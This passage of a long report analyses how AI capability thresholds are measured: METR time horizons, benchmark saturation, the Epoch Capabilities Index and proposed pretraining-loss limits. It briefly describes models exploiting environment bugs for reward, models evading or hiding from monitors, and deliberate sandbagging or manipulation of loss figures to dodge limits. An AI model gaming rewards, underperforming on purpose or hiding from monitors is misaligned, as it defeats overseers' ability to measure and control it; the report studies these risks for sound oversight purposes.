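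The table illustrates the problem using two invented curves, for models with horizons of 12 and 60 hours.

| Task length | Success rate, 12-hour horizon | Success rate, 60-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 68% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 56% |

The curves are close together for tasks of up to about four hours, which are most of the tasks. They differ most at 30 hours, but on ten tasks of that length the second model would pass only about two more than the first on average, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

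The first row also looks wrong, because the model with the longer horizon does worse on the easiest tasks. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a much longer task length. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

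A few tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons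 themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This helps forecasters much more than anyone writing a release rule, because a forecaster mostly needs the doubling time, while a cut-off depends on the level of the time horizon itself. If a developer set its cut-off at 40 hours, a model measured at 20 hours could have a true horizon of 46 hours, which is above the cut-off.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An early-warning threshold set at 3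 minutes would have given far less notice before a model reached 30 minutes than one would expect from a tenfold gap.

### More tasks and longer tasks

Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

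The improvement lasted about three weeks, until METR added Opus 4.6. That model's upper bound is 5.5 times its estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Adding more tasks at lengths a model had already mastered would hardly have helped, because the model would have passed most of them.

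When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November 20, 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Citing *The Information*, Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon grows to 40 hours in a little over six months, and OpenAI released Astra about seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

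A long task has to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as when each repair to a complex program exposes another fault. A test designer can't create one by stringing short tasks together. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

### What longer tasks cost

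Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, so ten specialists working 40 hours a week would need eight weeks. METR bases its task lengths on successful attempts, so if half of all attempts failed after taking just as long, the specialists would need sixteen weeks.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about eleven weeks after Opus 4.5. Timing people on the tasks would take up most of a gap that long, even if everyone succeeded. METR would also have to write and check the tasks beforehand, and evaluating a new model usually takes at least another one to two weeks.

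The cost also grows with the models' ability. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and tasks must become ten times longer to stay equally far ahead of the models. A new set of 50 tasks would then take 320 hours per task and 32,000 hours in total. If the first set costs a million dollars, as estimated, the second would cost about ten million.

That is affordable for a company that can commit $1 billion to subsidising Daybreak, as OpenAI did. Time is the harder constraint, because a person working full-time needs eight weeks for a 320-hour task, and hiring more people doesn't shorten any one attempt. METR can save time by estimating task lengths instead of measuring them, but then a task listed at 40 hours might take 10 or 160.

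Longer tasks must also be relevant to the capability the threshold covers. METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, so adding month-long tasks of the same kind would help a company judge whether its model can automate AI research. It would provide very little evidence about whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory work.

### Replacing the items

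Designers can also keep a test at the same difficulty but regularly replace its items, to counter contamination and repeated tuning to the same items. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's older suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. New tasks on new topics would make that harder. Designers can keep items private too, although Akhtar and colleagues detected no benefit from this in their small sample.

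Replacing a benchmark's tasks with new ones doesn't help once a model has mastered the skill being tested. A model that has learned to repair programs of a certain size will repair new programs of that size just as easily, so the new version will start out saturated.

Updating a test makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated time horizons of existing models changed, mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. Suppose a spring model scores 60% on the spring version of a test and an autumn model scores 72% on the autumn version. If the spring model scores 70% on the autumn version, most of the apparent progress came from easier items. The developer therefore has to run older models on every new version and reset the cut-off, since 65% on the spring version corresponds to a higher score on the autumn version.

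### Open-ended work

Some tests have no maximum score, so they can still distinguish between models after conventional benchmarks have saturated. For example, a model asked to speed up a program can always try to make it faster, and a model running a simulated company can always make more money.

Choosing a cut-off for a release rule is difficult. With experimental software, Claude Opus 4.6 made a kernel 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. A company setting a new cut-off at 1,000-fold would need a reason to think that a dangerous model could reach it and a harmless one could not.

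An open-ended score may also stop rising for reasons unrelated to ability. A kernel cannot run faster than the chip allows, and the rules of a simulated company limit its profit. A model might also earn more in the simulation by exploiting a bug than by managing well. METR already has people check suspicious runs for such shortcuts in its ordinary tasks, and a shortcut can raise a score further when the score has no fixed maximum.

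Another way to get open-ended tasks is to take them from real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Similarly, Newsroom America reported that OpenAI found in November that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

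Open-ended tests currently have plenty of headroom, but people have to judge the results, which is slower and less consistent than automated scoring. The headroom can also shrink quickly. A year ago, on its own open-ended task of designing new tests for AI systems, METR rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

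### Problems nobody has solved

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knows. Epoch AI's FrontierMath open problems are mathematical questions with no known solution. First Proof, a separate project, gives AI systems mathematical research problems whose solutions have not been published. Neither project requires timing people on the problems, as METR's approach does.

However, each problem can be used only once. After someone publishes a solution, later models may have trained on it, so their success would no longer be evidence of ability. Evaluators can still compare models fairly by giving them a fresh batch at the same time. If First Proof posted a batch in June, three generations of one company's models could all try it that day. The next generation would need another batch of unknown difficulty, so the older models would have to try that one too for a fair comparison.

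Failures on these problems are hard to interpret because a problem may be far beyond any current system or impossible as stated. Even if all ten problems in a batch are solvable, a model that fails them all could still have a success rate of up to 26% on problems of that kind (at 95% confidence). Someone also has to check the proof of any success, although in mathematics a proof checker can sometimes do this.

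Tests built from open problems usually leave headroom above the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. A model could help a novice make a known biological weapon long before it could solve an open problem in biology, so failing at the open problem is no reason to release it without safeguards. Such tests are better suited to the Critical thresholds, which concern things that few or no experts can do. ZeroPath's CatastropheBench applies the idea to cybersecurity, and success there would be strong evidence for a Critical rating.

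### Where to put the testing effort

A designer with a limited budget has to choose between tests just ahead of current models and tests for much more severe abilities, which perhaps no model will pass for years. Bova and colleagues analyze this choice using their single scale of severity and their measure of test sensitivity. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so tests never exaggerate the danger, and that evaluators estimate a model's danger by the most severe level it has demonstrated.

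Under these assumptions, the estimate is a lower bound and lags behind the model's true level. Results also carry over from one model to the next. If the last model was at level 4 and the new one is at level 5, only tests between those levels provide new information, so a suite that stops at level 4 provides none.

Their main example uses a scale from 0 to 10, with the capability threshold at 5. They compare two suites, one four times as sensitive as the other, and calculate the chance that each suite never detects the threshold crossing, even when models reach level 10.

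| Where the testing is | Crossing missed, more sensitive suite | Crossing missed, less sensitive suite |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all levels | Almost never | Just under 10% |
| Very little above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Very little above level 6, with the threshold also above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The last row is the most relevant to saturation. A test's sensitivity at low capability levels is of almost no use once the threshold is above those levels.

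Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse, with little testing up to level 6 and much more above it. The more sensitive suite eventually detects the crossing, but about one level later than with even testing. Until then, evaluators badly underestimate how dangerous the models are, and may be unprepared for the first alarming result. Bova and colleagues therefore advise dividing the effort between tests near current models' abilities, which keep the estimate close to the truth, and tests of more severe abilities, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

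The advice seems sound, but the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of real test suites in this way. The paper also assumes that tests never overstate a model's danger, which is a poor fit for saturated tests. A harmless model may pass a hard biology quiz, and under that assumption evaluators would take the pass as proof of danger. A developer that followed the paper literally might therefore spend too little on making its existing tests harder for harmless models to pass.

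The single scale is another simplification. A company might have excellent tests for severe cyberattacks and almost none for severe biological threats, and an average over the two would hide the gap. Applying the model to each area separately would be safer.

### When to retire a benchmark

These remedies only delay saturation, so a developer also needs to decide, before a test matters to a release, when it will stop relying on that test. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing, because staff with a tight deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false alarm. They could easily do so by declaring the benchmark saturated.

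The decision to retire a test suite should depend on the upper bound of a model's time horizon rather than the estimate. Suppose a release rule requires stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, but the upper bound was 66 hours, so METR's suite could not show that the model was below the cut-off. The suite could still have cleared weaker models, so the developer could retire it for its strongest models only.

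Work on a replacement has to begin much earlier. If it takes six months and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons will grow about 3.2-fold before the replacement is ready. For a suite that is reliable up to 16 hours, work therefore has to start by the time the best model reaches 5 hours. Opus 4.5 was at about that level in late 2025. Even starting then would have been too late, because Opus 4.6 more than doubled the horizon in two and a half months. A developer should therefore plan for the fastest recent progress rather than the average.

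As a test nears its ceiling, evaluators should also check whether the tasks that models still fail are defective. When only a dozen are left, the upper bound depends almost entirely on them. If 27.8% of them were defective, as in the *MMGist* study, evaluators would have to remove about three.

The developer should run both the old and new tests on the same models for at least one generation. If those models include some on each side of the old cut-off, the developer can see which score on the new test corresponds to that cut-off. It should set the new cut-off before testing the model it hopes to release.

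The replacement test may still be late, given that only eleven weeks separated Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the release rule should state what happens until the test is ready. The developer could keep the stronger safeguards on every model that the old test can no longer clear, and lift them only when a model scores below the cut-off on the new test.

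## Capability indices and pretraining loss as limits

If a replacement test arrives late, a developer needs another way to measure its newest model's capability. One option is a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Another is pretraining loss, which requires no benchmark tasks because it measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their models.

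### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI calculates the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who first applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It resembles item response theory, except that it treats a whole benchmark as one item:

- Expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

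C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

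Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and only model B has been tested on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 170 |

If A is at 130, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 130, because A scores 50% on it. B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts B 20 points higher, at 150. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark 10 points above B, at 160. C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts C at 170, 40 points above A, although A and C have no test in common.

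The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had seen some of the easy benchmark's answers during training and would otherwise have scored 73%, its true position would be 140, and C's would be 160. The actual index uses many models to connect its benchmarks, so one contaminated score distorts the results less.

The slope affects how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better, but is less useful for stronger ones. For models with index scores of 162 and 166, the formula predicts 97.0% and 98.7% on ARC-AGI, and 79% and 84% on WeirdML. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks tends to have a shallow slope, so it can take longer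 to saturate.

### When a model tops every benchmark

An index can still measure capability after any one of its benchmarks saturates, but not after all of them do. If a model gets everything right on every benchmark, its scores provide a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. METR had this problem with its longest tasks.

As scores approach 100%, small differences have large effects on the capability that the formula implies. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points, but going from 98% to 99% adds 7. One faulty item in a test of 100 could therefore shift the implied capability by more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 4 points on the public index. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch treats it as 99.9%, which at this slope puts the model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch used 99%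 instead, the same perfect score would put the model 46 points above it.

Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments that put the benchmarks on a common scale. A model that scored above 90% on 38 of the 41 benchmarks would have at most three scores in that range, so it would get no index value. That is better than assigning it an arbitrary value, but a developer with a cut-off on the index would have no result for the model it was most worried about.

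When Epoch adds a harder benchmark, it has to estimate the benchmark's difficulty from models that mostly fail it. Suppose model C, at 170, scores 2% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1. This puts the benchmark's difficulty at 209, and a stronger model that scores 50% on it also gets 209. If C had scored 4%, both figures would be 202. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should improve as more models do well on these benchmarks, but a developer has to decide on release before then.

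### One number for many abilities

The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but chose the simplest statistical model to see whether it would work. The index predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithm (R² = 0.85). Scores on GPQA Diamond alone, a selection of GPQA's science questions, accounted for 75%.

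Exceptions to the index's predictions matter for release rules. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software index, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

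A rule that required safeguards against automated AI research at a general index of 165 would cover Astra and exempt Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scores higher on the software index, which measures part of that work. The general index is even less suitable for a biological threshold, because a model can gain several points from mathematics without getting any better at virology. A separate index for each danger would be more relevant, but each would need many good benchmarks, and several existing biology tests are close to saturation.

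An index is more useful for comparing models. It can support the argument that a new model is no more capable than one already assessed, as Anthropic argued for Claude Opus 4.8, as long as the new model isn't unusually strong in a dangerous area.

### The indices that Anthropic and OpenAI use

Anthropic introduced AECI, its own version of the index, in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview under the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes, says Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and added its own benchmarks. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

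Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Anthropic can keep adding harder internal benchmarks, which may postpone saturation, but outsiders cannot recalculate the index or check how Anthropic chose the benchmarks in it.

OpenAI has its own version, OECI. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how coding agents speed up its work, groups the index with lines of code changed and experiments run as measures of research output. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement depends partly on how quickly a generation's worth of progress arrives, and an index could measure that progress.

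The rate at which the index rises matters more to Anthropic than its level, because one of the company's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its assessment of the company, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The central estimate is at the threshold, but the range includes values well below it.

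A rate is also sensitive to errors in the scale. If Epoch or Anthropic overestimated the difficulty of its newest benchmarks by five index points, a true gain of ten points in a year could look like fifteen.

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for the faster pace. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. nostalgebraist, a writer on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, a change visible in the public index. Both companies may have had the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.

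This explanation is plausible because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. But METR also saw internal evidence that it could not publish, and the index alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, since a one-time boost would leave Anthropic's models improving at a steady, faster rate, while automation could make the rate keep rising.

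### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

- Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

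N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is exp(loss), so loss is log-perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from the simple process of learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that he published OpenAI's own figures, which the company measures on its internal source code. The table combines figures from that report and from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that loss assigns to the correct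 token, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | The start of groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he expects |

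Loss has some advantages over a benchmark because it needs no answer key or human graders, and a developer can measure it before the model has learned to answer questions or use tools. There is also earlier evidence that loss is related to ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on other tasks if they had the same loss. However, the models in that study shared the same training data, architecture and tokenizer, which competing companies' models do not.

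Loss also usually falls when a company finds a more efficient training method, which can produce a stronger model without more computing power. A limit on computing power would miss that improvement. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) cites an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training.

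### Pachocki's proposal and its difficulties

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea and called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while.

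*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Pretraining loss is hard to compare between companies, has no direct connection to tests that could guide decisions, and leaves out progress made after pretraining. Its floor is also unknown.

Comparing pretraining loss across companies is difficult partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If another model splits the same document into 900 tokens and has the same total loss, its average is 1.00, which looks worse even though both models predict the document equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would also need a common test text. Larsen and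 colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think a third party could create one fairly easily.

Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could connect a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after a model had produced that mathematics. A limit of 0.70 might therefore take effect too late to prevent a dangerous ability, or might hold back models that pose little additional risk.

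The floor exists because no model can predict text perfectly. A programmer who names a variable often has several equally good options, and nothing earlier in the file determines the choice. A model with a loss of 0.70 would have almost no room to improve if the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.65, but plenty if it were 0.40. Loss can therefore saturate too, and developers would find out only when it stopped falling.

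### The acceleration since early 2026

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent rate.

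This comparison partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, therefore thinks the sudden fall may mostly be OpenAI catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the rate should slow once the backlog is used up. The data so far cannot distinguish such a catch-up from a lasting acceleration, because they cover less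 than a year after the break.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text and may not have corrected for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

ECI does not show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a December 5 research note in which METR hypothesises that the two measures disagree because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. A model that benefits more from thinking at length can score higher on benchmarks without any improvement in its loss. Because of this disagreement, a limit on loss would have become much more urgent in 2026, but a limit on the index would not.

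### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important limitation of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with AECI scores for some older models, as tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

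| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, enough to raise a score from 50% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost equal losses and index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

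These examples are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, since he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements and lists progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. They also come from a time when OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled, so almost any progress had to come from elsewhere.

Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the figure. With almost no effort, they could change the training method or the test format so that a model's loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 is trained to give one token in every 200 a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. Its loss rises to about 0.77, which would hide nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate. If those tokens are unimportant, users will not notice the difference.

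An index has a similar weakness. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a limit would give them a reason to lower them. Failing benchmarks on purpose might be easier to detect, because outsiders can test a released model but usually can't access the version from before reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn a reward by exploiting a fault may learn to look for such faults elsewhere. A limit on pretraining would not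 make this much worse if companies already do as much reinforcement learning as they usefully can.

Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these with OpenAI and other companies, and Kaplan thinks the measures could complement Dario Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after training.

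This set covers more of the danger than loss alone does, and a model's ability to evade monitoring is closely related to the milestone in Pachocki's proposal. But the other measures are harder to apply. An index of overall capability loses its upper bound when its benchmarks saturate, and METR's estimate of the acceleration of research still had a wide range after months of work at Anthropic. Loss is the least complete of the four measures, but it is probably the easiest to calculate, so it makes sense to keep it. The companies can't yet compare their loss figures directly, because each uses its own code as the test text, but they can compare how fast the figures fall.

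### Gaming, unused progress and the case for a limit

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They consider manipulation a serious problem. In their deliberately crude example, a company trains a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model is still extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the test text.

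An auditor would notice this at once, but there are probably subtler methods. To catch those, auditors would have to read the training code and examine the data. They might also need to train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and its loss would no longer measure the same thing.

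A limit would also let unused progress, or an "overhang", build up. Companies could keep looking for better training methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, the delayed progress could arrive all at once. Suppose developers stop at a loss of 0.76 for a year, while their research continues at a pace that would have lowered it by 0.156. When the limit ends, a single training run could take them to about 0.60. They would pass through the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, with no time to study models at intermediate levels.

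Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They argue mainly that a delay is useful even if progress is faster afterwards, unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good. In the example, people would have a year to improve monitoring and security while working with weaker models. Companies could also lift the limit in small steps, or keep it. Nearly every way of slowing AI development causes some overhang, and this one causes less than a limit on all capabilities would, because models could keep improving after pretraining.

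That last advantage is also a weakness. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Such a model could probably help build more capable ones without breaking the limit. They conclude that the proposal is incomplete, but that this is harmful only if it displaces better measures. They expect a first standard would more likely lead to additional limits, and that people would notice and correct the worst manipulation.

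Their confidence depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki's post does not name one. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, although this would be far harder to enforce than a limit on one number. They are less worried than Pachocki about where to set the limit, because they think AI development should slow down now in any case. Someone who disagrees has more reason to ask how dangerous a model with a particular loss would be.

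### A limit on training is not a release rule

A release rule lets a developer build a dangerous model as long as it applies the required safeguards before giving people access, whereas under Pachocki's limit the developer would not train the model. Anthropic's loss curve illustrates the difference, since it includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic's pause on general releases does not stop it from building such models or using them internally.

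A limit on training therefore suits dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model that speeds up the development of its successor or gets around the controls on it. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but the company has to recognise the ability before it can apply them. With a limit on loss, developers would have to show that their monitoring had reached the agreed milestone before they trained a stronger model, and nobody would have to show that a model lacked a particular ability.

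That avoids the problem of ruling out abilities with saturated tests, but it creates a similar problem for monitoring, because a model that seems to hide nothing might be either well behaved or good at hiding. The milestone would need tests with known answers. For example, researchers could secretly train some models to misbehave, and developers could count how many the monitors caught.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check compliance with a training limit than with a release rule. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but only people with access to its computers can tell whether it has trained one past the limit. A company that expected its competitors to cheat would have less reason to comply, so a training limit depends more on outside inspection.

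Companies would still need release rules for every model below the limit. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical in cybersecurity when Pachocki made his proposal, and a limit on future pretraining would not determine who should have access to its hacking abilities. A developer at the limit could also use reinforcement learning to make the next model much better at hacking or laboratory planning. The pretraining loss would stay the same, so the developer would have to find out by other means which safeguards the new model needed.

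## Risk reports, outside assessors and legal duties in place of cut-off scores

A limit on pretraining loss would restrict which models a developer trains, but it would not show whether a finished model is safe to release. Instead of using cut-off scores, where a test result triggers a safeguard, Anthropic now describes in writing what its models can do and what protections it has, and argues that the overall risk is acceptable.

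Saturation does less damage to such an argument because test scores are only part of it. The company in the earlier example can no longer argue that its model is too weak to threaten a water utility once the model breaks into 49 of the 50 practice networks. It can still argue that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with such an attack and that its monitors would catch most of the rest, and it can test both claims.

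### From fixed tests to two lists of safeguards

Anthropic began to move away from fixed tests in October 2024. Its policy had specified tests in advance, but the revised version required the company to show that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds. Anthropic made this change because the most accurate tests were revised too often for the board to approve them beforehand, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached that level.

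Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went further. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself separately from what it thinks all frontier developers should do, and the company does not promise to follow the second list if other developers don't. The table summarises both lists as of July 2026.

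| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
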